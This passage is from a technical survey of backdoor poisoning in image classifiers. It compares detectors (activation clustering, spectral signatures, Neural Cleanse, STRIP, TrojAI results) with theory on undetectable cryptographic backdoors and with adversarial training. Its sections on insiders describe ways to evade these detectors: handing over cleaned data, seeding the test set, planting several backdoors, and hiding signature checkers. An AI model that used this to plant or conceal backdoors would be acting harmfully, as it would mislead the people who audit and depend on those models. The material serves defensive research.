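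An auditor without access to the network's weights can still use methods such as LIME that need only its outputs. These are slower, and one of the three that Lin and colleagues tested took more than 75 seconds per image on VGG-16. That is fast enough to investigate a few suspicious images but too slow to check every image a busy classifier receives.

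## Comparative tests: detectors that do not rely on explanations

Detectors such as SentiNet need an image that contains the trigger. Other methods can find a backdoor before anyone uses it, by looking for traces in the training data or the network. The methods available to a defender depend mainly on whether they have the training data, the network or both.

### With the training data: activation clustering and spectral signatures

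A network trained on poisoned traffic signs gives the label "speed limit" to real speed-limit signs and to stop signs with a yellow square. It reaches that label for different reasons, so the two kinds of image should produce different features inside the network. Activation clustering, which IBM researchers proposed in 2018, looks for this split in four steps:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
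2. Run every training image through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Sort the images by label and compress each image's activations to about ten numbers.
4. Divide each class into two groups with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.

K-means always returns two groups, even for a clean class, so the defender has to judge whether the split indicates poisoning. One sign of poisoning is that one group is much smaller than the other. A more reliable check is to retrain without the suspicious group and see how the new network classifies it. If the network classifies images labelled "speed limit" as stop signs, those labels were probably false.

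Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used a score instead of clusters. For each class, the defender subtracts the average feature vector h̄ from every image's features h, finds the direction v in which the remainders vary most, and computes

score = ((h − h̄) · v)²

The defender then removes the images with the highest scores and retrains. The usual number to remove is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned images the defender expects. Tran and colleagues proved that the poisoned and clean images separate along v if

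‖μ_clean − μ_poison‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε

The left side is the squared distance between the average features of the two groups, and σ² is an upper limit on the variance within each group in any direction. ε is the poisoned share of the class, which must be below one half. If 10% of the class is poisoned, the averages must be about 7.7σ apart. At 1% they must be about 24.5σ apart, so the guarantee is harder to obtain when the attacker poisons less of the class.

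Both methods assume that poisoned images are a minority of their class and have distinctive features. Clean-label poisoning makes the second assumption less likely to hold, because the altered images belong to the class.

### With only the model: Neural Cleanse

A defender without the training data can try to reconstruct the trigger from the finished network, which is known as trigger inversion. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) did this separately for every class t, searching for the mask m and pattern p that minimise

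average over x of L(f((1 − m)x + mp), t) + λ‖m‖₁

The variable x ranges over a small set of clean images, f is the network, and the loss L is low when the network labels the altered image t. The term ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask's values, which is roughly the number of pixels the trigger covers. The search adjusts λ to keep the trigger as small as possible while the network still labels about 99% of the altered images t.

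In a clean network, it should take a large patch to turn every kind of sign into a speed-limit sign. If there is a backdoor, a few pixels should be enough. Neural Cleanse therefore looks for a class whose trigger is much smaller than the others, using the index

|size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the sizes from their median. The constant 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a bell curve. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its trigger is smaller than the median and its index is above 2. The sizes below are invented.

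| Class | Trigger size (pixels) | Distance from median | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | 9 | 59 | 6.1 |
| No entry | 58 | 10 | 1.0 |
| No overtaking | 62 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Pedestrian crossing | 64 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Yield | 66 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Roundabout | 70 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Stop | 72 | 4 | 0.4 |
| School | 75 | 7 | 0.7 |
| Keep right | 79 | 11 | 1.1 |
| Road works | 85 | 17 | 1.8 |

The median size is 68, halfway between 66 and 70. The distances from the median, in order, are 2, 2, 4, 4, 6, 7, 10, 11, 17 and 59, so the MAD is 6.5. Multiplying by 1.4826 gives 9.64, and the index for "speed limit" is 59 / 9.64 = 6.1. No other class is flagged.

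Medians are useful here because one extreme value barely moves them, but an attacker can plant more than one backdoor. If the next three classes in the table also had nine-pixel triggers, all four would have an index of 2.8 and Neural Cleanse would still flag them. With a fifth such class, the index would drop to 0.7 and Neural Cleanse would flag nothing.

The search also assumes that one trigger works on images from every class. If the trigger works only on stop signs, the defender has to search each pair of source and target classes, which takes 90 searches instead of ten when there are ten classes. A small mask also can't represent a trigger that warps the whole image or applies a colour filter to it.

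### With only live inputs: STRIP

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) needs only the network's output probabilities and some clean images. It blends each incoming image with many of the clean ones, perhaps 100, and measures how uncertain the network is about each blend. The measure is entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability the network gives to class i. A blend of a stop sign and a roundabout sign is a confusing picture, and a network split evenly between the two labels has an entropy of 1 bit. If the image also has a yellow square that remains visible in the blend, a backdoored network may give "speed limit" a probability of 99%. With the last 1% on one other label, the entropy is only about 0.08 bits. The defender averages the entropy over all the blends and flags the image if the average is below a threshold, set beforehand so that only about 1% of clean images would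 fall below it.

STRIP assumes that the trigger survives blending and overrides whatever else is in the picture. A warp may not survive, since the second image adds its own undistorted edges. STRIP can also miss a trigger that works only on stop signs, because blending makes the sign look less like a stop sign.

### Adversarial examples as a probe

In *Adversarial-Inspired Backdoor Defense via Bridging Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (AAAI 2025), Yin, Wang and colleagues used adversarial examples to find poisoned training images. They trained networks on data that was 10% poisoned, then applied projected gradient descent to every image and counted the steps until the predicted label changed. For all six attacks they tried, triggered images generally needed more steps than clean ones. They attribute this to the network tying the trigger so strongly to the target label that small changes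 have little effect.

They also found that when a triggered image did change label, it often went back to its true one. This happened at least 40% of the time in every attack, while choosing at random among the nine other classes would give 11%. The method uses both findings:

1. Train a network on all the data, poison included.
2. Attack each training image, recording the number of steps and the new label.
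3. Rank the images by steps, after an adjustment that moves images with small gradients up the list.
4. Give the top 20% their new labels and retrain for a few rounds. Repeat with 18%, 16% and so on until clean accuracy is close to that of the original network.

On CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate fell from 99.73% to 0.33%, and clean accuracy fell from 86.8% to 85.0%. On German traffic signs, the success rate fell from 99.62% to 0.08%. The ranking flagged 98.35% of the poisoned CIFAR-10 images and 1.35% of the clean ones.

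With 5,000 poisoned images among 50,000, about 80 poisoned images go undetected at those rates and about 600 clean ones get new labels. Eighty images can be enough for a backdoor, so the relabelling probably matters as much as the detection. When a stop sign with a yellow square gets its correct label back, training on it teaches the network to ignore the square. Giving the suspicious images random labels instead left an average attack success rate of 1.26%.

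Yin and colleagues also compared other ways of finding poisoned images. A baseline using the network's activations found 99.8% of BadNets images. On SIG, an attack that adds a faint wave pattern, it found only 21% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 36% of the clean ones, which is worse than chance. SCALE-UP, which multiplies pixel values and checks whether the label stays the same, flagged 32% of both poisoned and clean images, which is no better than chance.

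The method worked less well at 1% poisoning, where the backdoor affects the network less strongly and triggered images are harder to tell from clean ones. This seriously limits its use against insiders, who may need to poison much less than 1% of the images. If 50 of 50,000 images were poisoned, a false alarm rate of 1.35% would produce about 670 false alarms.

### TrojAI's blind tests

The people who invent a detector usually also choose the attacks they test it on. TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, gave the two jobs to different groups. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes how evaluators built 19,264 networks, about half of them with backdoors. About 6,800 of the networks were image classifiers. Research teams developed detectors on one set of networks, and NIST ran the detectors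 on other networks that the teams never saw.

The main measure eventually became the AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random backdoored network a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. In the four image classification rounds of 2020 and early 2021, the best trigger inversion methods scored between 0.91 and 0.93. Another team scored between 0.61 and 0.71 in three of those rounds. The reported score in a September 2022 round was 0.86.

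These are good results for a blind test, but as with SentiNet, most alarms will be false if backdoors are rare. If a detector catches 90% of backdoored networks and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones, and one network in 100 has a backdoor, only about one alarm in twelve will point to a real backdoor.

False alarms were a persistent problem in TrojAI, partly because untampered networks also learn shortcuts. A network that has mostly seen cows on grass may respond to a patch of grass much as it would to a planted trigger. One team developed Ex-Ray to address this. It compares the features that a reconstructed trigger changes with those that already distinguish the two classes, and if they largely overlap, it treats the trigger as natural. Reese and colleagues report that this improved Neural Cleanse's accuracy by 25%. They also note that natural triggers are common in networks without adversarial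 training, so this training could make planted triggers easier to recognise even where it doesn't remove them.

The evaluators made the triggers harder to find than a plain patch. Some worked only on one class, in one position or in one colour, and others were filters that changed the colours of the whole image. Trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach, but it struggled when several triggers led to the same class, and it needed a lot of computation. A method called K-Arm cut the scanning time by 62% to 99% by concentrating on the classes whose triggers were shrinking fastest.

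The main alternative was weight analysis, which needs no images. The defender takes many networks known to be clean or backdoored, computes statistics of their weights, such as averages and norms, and trains a classifier on those statistics to tell the two kinds apart. This is fast and worked best on small networks. It is easier when all the networks started from the same published model, because the defender can subtract the original weights and examine what changed.

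Detectors of either kind that worked on one set of networks often failed on another. When the evaluators tested submissions from three image rounds on the networks from all three, one team's detector did well in its own round and poorly in the other two. Another team's later submissions generalised better across rounds, so inexperience may be part of the problem. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining those of one team, although the gain didn't always hold on a further set of unseen networks.

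Researchers have also tried TrojAI's detection methods on models from public repositories, and have not identified any coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. This is slightly better evidence against such attacks than the absence of news reports, but the detectors could have missed triggers unlike those in the programme.

### Published defences under common conditions

*BackdoorBench* provides shared code for comparing attacks and defences. The 2024 version covers 20 attacks and 32 defences, with five poisoning rates, four network designs and four datasets. It reports results for 11,492 attack-defence pairings out of 51,200 possible combinations, so it leaves most of them untested.

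Abad and colleagues found in their review that 73% of defences had been tested only on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and that about 20% of papers used ImageNet. Only 58% considered an attacker who adapts to the defence, and about 5% reported how long the defence takes to run.

They then re-ran 15 defences with the default settings from the published code. The table shows the results for four of them on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, averaged over several attacks and network designs. Meta-Sift tries to pick out a clean subset of the poisoned data before training.

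| Defence | ASR, 0.5% poison | ASR, 1% poison | ASR, 5% poison | ASR, 20% poison | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 41% | 64% | 80% | 95% | 47–58% |
| SCALE-UP | 49% | 62% | 78% | 84% | 56–63% |
| Adversarial probing | 0% | 0% | 17% | 23% | 3–4% |
| Meta-Sift | 8% | 23% | 48% | 68% | 9–13% |

Without any defence, the attacks succeeded about 74% of the time on average. The four success rates with spectral signatures average 70%, so the method helped very little. The attacks succeeded less often at low poisoning rates, but that may only mean that they were weaker to begin with.

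The dataset may have made this test unfair to spectral signatures, because the method's guarantee requires poisoned images to be a minority of their class. Each CIFAR-100 class has only 500 training images. If an attacker relabels 1% of the 50,000 images, about half the images in the target class are poisoned, and at 20% the poisoned images outnumber the clean ones by about 20 to one. An insider who adds 50 images to a large class would be closer to the situation the method was designed for, though the features of the poisoned and clean images would then have to be further apart.

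Adversarial probing has a low attack success rate because the network it produces hardly works. Its clean accuracy was below 4% even when the data contained no poison, compared with over 70% for ordinary training. The default settings probably suit CIFAR-10 but not CIFAR-100, and Abad and colleagues acknowledge that leaving the defaults untuned may have made several defences look worse than they are. But a defender who doesn't know what attack to expect has little basis for tuning. The method is also missing from the ImageNet results, and some of its runs failed to finish within ten hours.

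Meta-Sift failed on CIFAR-100 but worked very well on ImageNet, where it kept clean accuracy at about 71% and the attack success rate below 2%. No other defence tested on ImageNet did both. The results also depend partly on chance. In ten runs of one BadNets attack, the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of the defences.

In a separate test of trigger inversion, they gave Neural Cleanse and two newer detectors ten poisoned networks to identify. The detectors found successful BadNets attacks across different network designs but missed Narcissus, a clean-label attack. The test apparently included no clean networks, so it can't show how often the detectors raise false alarms. These results fit Abbasi and colleagues' conclusion that data filters and trigger inversion work on reusable patches, but work poorly on triggers that differ from image to image and on backdoors written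 directly into the weights.

### When the insider controls the data or the test set

Activation clustering, spectral signatures and adversarial probing are all designed for poisoned data, so a labeller or data engineer can't defeat them just by poisoning it. But they find nothing if the training code added the trigger in memory or somebody edited the weights after training. An insider in charge of the data could also evade them by handing over a cleaned copy, unless the defender can check it against hashes recorded when training began.

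Neural Cleanse is a better choice if the defender distrusts the data. It needs the weights in use and a modest number of clean images, which an auditor could get by photographing traffic signs. The search doesn't use the images' true labels. The main risk is an insider who expects the audit and picks a warp, a trigger for a single class, or five target classes instead of one. A TrojAI team also developed GRASP, a backdoor training method that defeats gradient-based searches. Weight analysis needs no images, but someone other than the insider has to supply the reference networks.

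Abad and colleagues, like most researchers in this area, assume throughout that the defender has trusted clean images. An insider who controls the test set can break that assumption, and STRIP is particularly vulnerable. Suppose the defender uses 1,000 supposedly clean images to set STRIP's threshold so that it rejects the ten with the lowest entropy. If the insider has put the trigger on 100 of them, those ten will all be triggered images, and STRIP will let through about 90% of triggered images in use. Adversarial probing has a similar weakness, because it uses accuracy on clean images to decide how many images to relabel. Both methods are safer if someone outside the team keeps the reference images, as with those for checking heatmaps.

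## Theory: when adversarial training should defeat a backdoor

With the detectors described so far, a defender has to find some sign of a backdoor before acting on it. In adversarial training, the defender instead chooses a set of changes to the input and trains the network to ignore all of them, so a trigger in that set should stop working even if nobody knows what it looks like.

### Whether the trigger is inside the perturbation set

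Suppose a network gives the same label to an image x and to every x + δ with δ in the perturbation set S. If the trigger is in S, adding it to x can't change the label.

The same reasoning applies during training. Training on a clean stop sign pushes the network to output "stop" for every image within S of it, and training on a poisoned copy pushes it to output "speed limit" for every image within S of the copy. If the trigger fits inside an L∞ ball, each image lies in the ball around the other, so the network can't do both. Clean stop signs usually outnumber poisoned ones, so ignoring the trigger gives a lower training loss.

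But the argument gives no guarantee against the usual patch, which can exceed the perturbation budget. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values between 0 and 1. A 3 × 3 patch alters only 27 of them, but it can change each by up to 1, about 32 times the usual budget of 8/255. The patch can also exceed a comparable L2 budget. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.7, while the patch can reach √27, or about 5.2.

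Raising the budget until the patch fits doesn't work either. With a budget of 0.5, an opponent could turn every image into the same uniform grey, so a network that ignored all changes of that size would have to give every image the same label. A better option is to allow any change to a small rectangle and none elsewhere. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) points out that the argument holds for this set of changes too, but that researchers understand adversarial training against patches less well. One difficulty is finding the worst case, because a 3 × 3 patch has 900 possible positions in a CIFAR-10 image and the best contents may differ at each. One version of the defence therefore picks a random position and optimises only the contents.

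Whether adversarial training covers a trigger depends on how far the trigger moves the input at the time of the attack. In *Sleeper Agent* (2021), the attacker keeps every change to the training images within a small per-pixel bound, then activates the backdoor with an ordinary patch. A defender who measured only the training images would wrongly conclude that the trigger was within the set of perturbations covered by adversarial training.

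Adversarial training can also suppress triggers outside the perturbation set. A warp that shifts a sharp black-and-white edge by half a pixel changes some pixel values by about 0.5, yet Gao and colleagues found that adversarial training easily suppressed WaNet's warps, even with perturbation sets not defined in terms of warps. This is plausibly because the network recognises a warp from fine detail, which adversarial training makes an unreliable cue. We can therefore use the distance argument to identify some triggers that should fail, but not to predict which others will survive.

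*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that every backdoor defence relies on assumptions, stated or not. The guarantee here assumes that the trigger is in the set and that the network is constant over it. The second assumption also often fails, since even the robust models in Bunzel's collection withstood attacks on only about half of the CIFAR-10 images. A fixed trigger would probably succeed less often than attacks tailored to each image, but the guarantee doesn't cover the other half.

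### Spare capacity

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, asked what makes a backdoor possible. Their model has two classes, and the attacker uses dirty-label poisoning with a trigger that leaves an image's true class unchanged. The learner then picks any classifier that makes the fewest errors on the training data.

Their answer is a quantity they call memorisation capacity, the largest number of separate groups of unusual inputs to which the learner could assign arbitrary labels while still classifying ordinary inputs correctly. In the MNIST digits, for example, the pixel in the top left corner is always black, with a value of 0. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds the results, so the weight on that pixel has no effect on ordinary digits. An attacker can get the learner to set that weight to 100. Brightening the pixel to 0.3 then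 adds 30 to the score, which may be enough to change the label.

Manoj and Blum proved that a backdoor attack exists if the capacity for triggered images is at least one, and that no attack can meet their conditions for success if it is zero. A capacity of k allows k backdoors at once. For linear classifiers with d inputs, the capacity is at least d − s when the ordinary data vary in only s directions. If d is large enough compared with s, even a random trigger works, so the attacker doesn't need to know the data.

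The amount of poison that guarantees success is of order

(VC + log(1/δ)) / ε

Here ε is the share of triggered images on which the attack may fail, and δ is the chance that the whole attack fails. VC is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the available classifiers can label in every possible way. The size of the clean dataset doesn't appear in the formula, so the poisoning rate can fall towards zero as the dataset grows. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' successful attacks, which used very little poison. The formula greatly overestimates how much poison an attacker needs, because the VC dimension of a large network is enormous.

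Collecting more varied data doesn't necessarily remove spare capacity. Manoj and Blum give an example where inputs are spread over the whole interval from 0 to 1, the true label changes s times across it, and the learner's classifiers can change their predicted label up to d times. The capacity is then at least (d − s)/2, rounded down, because isolating one extra point takes two changes. Deep networks can fit even random labels, so they probably have a lot of room for backdoors.

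Adversarial training reduces this room. In the digit example, the opponent can brighten the corner pixel of any training image, so a weight of 100 now causes errors on clean digits.

### Robust loss as a warning sign

The robust loss is the share of examples that the classifier gets wrong after the worst allowed change. Manoj and Blum proved that if a defender minimises this loss on a large enough training set and the minimum is low, the classifier will also resist the backdoor on new images. They also proved that if the minimum is high, the defender can reject the training set as corrupted.

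The proof assumes that the defender knows the set of triggers the attacker may use, and that none of them changes an image's true class. It also assumes that the defender can minimise the robust loss exactly, which nobody can do efficiently for a large network. The amount of data needed depends on the VC dimension of the robust loss, which can be infinite even when the classifiers' VC dimension is finite.

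They tested the idea on MNIST with a small convolutional network. The trigger was a faint X in the top left corner that changed each pixel by at most 0.3. The training budget was also 0.3, so the trigger was, by design, inside the set of changes allowed in training. The inner search used projected gradient descent with 40 steps and ten restarts. The table gives the results for target class 0, with the adversarially trained network in the last two columns.

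| Poisoning rate | Backdoor success, ordinary training | Backdoor success, adversarial training | Robust loss on training data | Error on clean test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 9% | 2% |
| 5% | 100% | 0% | 13% | 3% |
| 15% | 100% | 1% | 24% | 3% |
| 20% | 100% | 0% | 27% | 3% |
| 30% | 100% | 5% | 41% | 6% |

The other nine target classes gave similar results, with a success rate of at most 6%. Even at a poisoning rate of 30%, clean images of other digits outnumbered poisoned ones by about 54,000 to about 26,000, so the network still had a lower training loss if it ignored the X.

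The robust loss on the training data rose by roughly the poisoning rate. This makes sense, because a network that ignores the X gives a poisoned image its true label, which counts as an error because the image's training label is false. With ordinary training, the robust loss was 100% at every poisoning rate, including zero, so it could not be used to detect poisoning.

However, the warning works only for heavy poisoning. Manoj and Blum estimated the robust loss from 5,000 training images, so their estimate could be off by about two percentage points, whereas 50 poisoned images among 600,000 would raise the loss by less than a hundredth of a point. The defender also has to know what the loss would be without poison. It is about 9% on MNIST but usually much higher on CIFAR-10, where a rise of five points could easily have another cause.

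MNIST is also unusually favourable to the defence. Its pixels are mostly close to black or white, so a digit stays legible after a change of 0.3 per pixel. Manoj and Blum chose it partly for this reason, and they leave open how well the method detects backdoors in deep learning generally.

### Filtering and robust training

A defender could remove the poisoned images before training, or try to train a robust network on all the images. Manoj and Blum proved that, under similar assumptions, a defender who can do either can also do the other.

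If at most a third of the training set is poisoned, a filter keeps nearly all the clean examples, and some classifier has a low robust loss on what remains, then minimising the robust loss on that subset gives a classifier that resists triggers on new images. This holds even if the filter misses some poisoned images. Conversely, if at most a sixth is poisoned and a training method can produce a robust classifier even with twice that share of poison, the defender can use that method to build a filter. Intuitively, a robust classifier labels a poisoned stop sign "stop", which disagrees with the recorded label and so exposes the image.

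So a robust training method can't avoid the difficulty of filtering, at least in how much data it needs. The equivalence extends to computing time only when the defender can minimise the robust loss efficiently. That is possible for linear classifiers with suitable perturbation sets, but no one knows how to do it for deep networks in general.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In Manoj and Blum's model, the attacker controls some of the data and the defender does the training. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) instead gives the attacker control of training. It proves that such an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient test will find, if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

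Their first construction works on any classifier and uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature. The attacker adds a signature checker to the network. The checker treats one part of the input as the message and another as the signature, and overrides the normal output if the signature is valid. In an image, the signature could occupy the lowest bit of each colour value, so the trigger would change no value by more than 1/255.

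That trigger lies well inside a budget of 8/255, so the network isn't constant over the perturbation set. But projected gradient descent won't find the trigger, because that would require forging a signature. Even someone who can read the weights can't efficiently find an input on which the backdoored and original networks differ. They might still notice the signature checker, because this construction doesn't hide it.

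The second construction hides the backdoor from people who have the weights and the training data. It applies to networks with one hidden layer of fixed random weights, where training adjusts only the output layer. The attacker replaces the random weights with numbers that look random but contain a secret direction. Adding this direction to any input flips the sign of every hidden feature and therefore the predicted class. Distinguishing these weights from truly random ones would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. The result holds for any method of training the output layer, including methods designed for robustness.

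The distance argument still holds despite these results, because a network that is constant over S ignores every trigger in S. But a defender who receives a network from an untrusted trainer may have no efficient way to check that it is constant. For any robust training method that an attacker can backdoor undetectably, some networks pass every efficient test but have an adversarial example near every input.

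The second construction has two limits. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that it covers only single-layer networks with weights from a known random distribution, which ordinary image classifiers don't have. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) add that someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the lattice-based backdoor provides.

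Bogdanov and colleagues extended the idea to deep networks. In their construction, the tampered and honest networks are so similar statistically that even unlimited computing power would barely help to tell them apart. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and the later layers must neither stretch nor shrink differences too much. The backdoor makes two very different images produce almost the same output, whereas adversarial training usually looks for similar images with different outputs. They describe two other constructions from 2026 as closer to practical image classifiers. One comes with a proof that efficient tests can't detect it, and the other withstood several defences in experiments.

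### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender might still be able to remove an undetectable backdoor. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

The method comes from older work on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs, perhaps including 27 + 45. To find that sum, the user picks a random number, say 61, and asks the program for 27 + 61, which is 88, and 45 − 61, which is 84 modulo 100. The program then adds 88 and 84 to give 72, the right answer. All three steps are correct about 61% of the time, so the user repeats the process with other random numbers and takes the most common answer.

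When the true labels are close to a linear function of the input, the defender picks random points on a straight line through the input and extrapolates from the suspect model's answers. Each point on its own looks like an ordinary input, so an attacker could not corrupt most of them without ruining the model's accuracy. Repeating this and taking the median removes the influence of the few corrupted points. A second method works for yes-or-no inputs when the labelling rule is simple, such as a shallow decision tree. It uses the model to find which combinations of inputs matter, then estimates their weights from fresh data.

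Both methods require the suspect model only to have good average accuracy, which the defender can check. They also rely on assumptions about the true labels and the distribution of inputs, which are hard to satisfy for photographs. The proofs require inputs spread uniformly over a known region, and nobody has shown that "this is a stop sign" is close to a linear or low-degree function of pixels. The basic linear method also magnifies errors, so with 3,072 values per input, the suspect model's usual error would have to be about 60,000 times smaller than the error the defender will accept.

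Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Goldwasser and colleagues show that for arbitrary distributions, access to the suspect model doesn't make learning substantially easier, so the defender might as well train a new one.

Randomised smoothing needs less knowledge of the labels. The defender adds random noise to the input many times and averages the predictions, so that two nearby images get similar outputs no matter how the trainer built the network. The 2022 paper proves that this neutralises triggers much smaller than the noise. A malicious trainer who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger, and adding enough noise to neutralise it may make the classifier useless.

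### An insider who controls training

These results separate insiders who can only poison data from those who run the training. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that an insider who can only falsify labels can't give a backdoor the protection of a secret key. If training can learn the trigger rule from poisoned examples, a defender with as many examples, correctly sorted into triggered and ordinary inputs, can learn it by running the same training. The proof doesn't cover training images that the attacker has optimised around a secret, and it doesn't show how to get triggered examples, which is usually the hard part.

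Someone who controls the training code has more options. They could skip the adversarial training and claim it was done, although a standard attack on the finished network would probably expose this. They could run it honestly and then add a signature checker, which the same attack would not detect. With a suitable network, they could tamper only with the random numbers, so that the data, the training procedure and the weights would all pass inspection.

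Further training on clean data may not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to convert any network into an equivalent one, with one more layer, whose weights gradient descent leaves unchanged. A defender who noticed that the weights never changed would have good reason to be suspicious, but the backdoor would remain. In 2022 it was an open question whether the backdoors hidden in random weights could also survive further training.

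The most direct countermeasure is to verify the training. Cryptographic methods can prove that someone ran an agreed procedure on agreed data, but the proof must also cover the random numbers. The verifier can supply them, or several servers can generate them jointly, which works if at least one server is honest. If a team checks training by repeating it, someone other than the code's author should generate the random starting weights, using software that the insider can't alter. Formal proofs of training take much more computation than the training itself and, like a repeated run, can't reveal a backdoor in the agreed procedure.

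## Controlled experiments: adversarial training on poisoned images

Experiments on real images usually assume that the insider has poisoned some of the data but doesn't run the training. An honest team then applies adversarial training to all of the data. Even with this weaker attacker, the results seem to conflict. A 2020 study found that adversarial training makes backdoors work better, while a 2022 study found that the right version of it almost eliminates them.

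### A patch that works better on robust networks

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, trained pairs of networks on the same poisoned images, one normally and one adversarially. The adversarial training used an L∞ budget of 0.3 on MNIST (where pixel values run from 0 to 1) and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For their clean-label attack, they put a patch in the bottom right corner of some target-class images, 3 × 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 21 × 21 on ImageNet. Unlike Turner and colleagues, they didn't use a surrogate model to strengthen the attack, because the extra perturbations might have interfered with the adversarial training.

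| Data | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under adversarial attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.0% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

The attack success rate also rose when the researchers used an L2 ball, doubled the number of filters in the network, or put the patch in a random corner. On CIFAR-10 with only 1% of the images poisoned, it rose from 15.2% to 88.9%. Even with a single-pixel trigger, it rose from 31.1% to 69.8%.

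To find out why, they compared saliency maps and saw that the adversarially trained network relied more on large, recognisable features. Adversarial training makes a network rely less on cues that a small change could erase. A bold patch survives small changes, and every training image that has it also has the same label, so it is an unusually dependable cue. They show only a few maps, but the explanation is plausible.

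A second reason is probably that adversarial training, which perturbs every image throughout training, may help the attacker by making the poisoned images harder to classify. Turner and colleagues made clean-label patches work by perturbing the poisoned images to have this effect.

One trigger sets the blue channel to zero in a small region, which people barely notice. Weng and colleagues describe it as a non-robust feature, yet adversarial training raised its success rate on CIFAR-10 from 33.5% to 72.4%. This looks like a counterexample, but small perturbations can't remove the trigger, because changing a blue value from 150 to 0 is a change of 150 steps and the training budget was eight.

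The NeurIPS meta-review of the paper questioned whether "trade-off" was the best description. It suggested a narrower claim, that robust models rely on different features and therefore tend to pick up triggers that are consistent with the image's class. This fits the data better, because adversarial training could not have strengthened the attack with false labels, which already succeeded 100% of the time on an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network.

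The narrower claim is still a concern for a team that doesn't fully trust its data contributors. If the team uses this kind of adversarial training, a contributor can plant a backdoor with correctly labelled images, without a surrogate or an explanation tool.

The poisoned images were also hard to find. Weng and colleagues applied spectral signatures to the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks and counted how many of the removed images were poisoned. At poisoning rates of 5%, 1% and 0.5%, the share was 50.1%, 10.6% and 5.2%. All the poisoned images were in one class of 5,000, so they made up 50%, 10% and 5% of that class. Spectral signatures therefore did about as well as removing images from the class at random, and so did activation clustering.

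Neural Cleanse did better. It partly reconstructed a complex watermark from the adversarially trained network, and retraining with the reconstruction cut the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 from 92.7% to 1.2%. The rate fell only to 39.3% on an ordinarily trained network. However, that network had learned the watermark from falsely labelled images, so the difference may not be entirely due to adversarial training.

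### Matching the perturbation to the trigger

Gao and colleagues tested more kinds of perturbation on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Besides perturbations within L∞ and L2 balls, they used spatial ones, which shift pixels, and perceptual ones, which are limited by how different the image looks. Their triggers included a clean-label checkerboard patch, a faint Hello Kitty picture blended into the whole image, and the image warping used by WaNet.

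With L∞ training, their results for the patch on CIFAR-10 resembled those of Weng and colleagues at smaller budgets. The attack success rate rose with the budget and was still 100% at 12/255, where clean accuracy had dropped to about 80%. At 16/255 the success rate was close to zero, but clean accuracy was only about 70%.

Gao and colleagues therefore call the earlier finding incomplete because it ignored the effect of the budget. That is a little unfair, since the supplement by Weng and colleagues includes a CIFAR-10 network trained with a budget of 16/255. The patch still succeeded 100% of the time, though accuracy was 62.8%, and few users would accept such a large loss. The amount of poison may explain the different results, since Weng and colleagues put the patch on half of the target class, while Gao and colleagues put it on 250 images, or 5% of the class. The networks also differed.

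Spatial perturbations were much more effective against the patch. At the smallest budget, the attack success rate was 3.03% and clean accuracy was 84.21%. Gao and colleagues suggest that the shifts distort the patch too much for the network to learn to rely on it. Most of the patches they tested were checkerboards, which may be especially vulnerable because shifting them by a fraction of a pixel mixes black with white. A square of a single colour would blur only at its edges, so it might be harder to suppress.

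For the blended picture, the pattern reversed. L∞ training with a budget of just 4/255 reduced the attack's success rate from 98.47% to 4.56%, with a clean accuracy of 87.17%. Spatial training left the success rate at around 80%. This makes sense because Hello Kitty is still recognisable after a slight distortion, while small changes in brightness across the image can hide much of a faint picture.

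Based on the distance argument, we would not have expected L∞ training to succeed here. A 10% blend can change a pixel by up to 25 steps, which exceeds the budget of four. But most pixels change by less than that, and the adversary in training can alter all 3,072 colour values at once. The blended picture may therefore be too unreliable for the network to use, even though the budget doesn't fully cover it.

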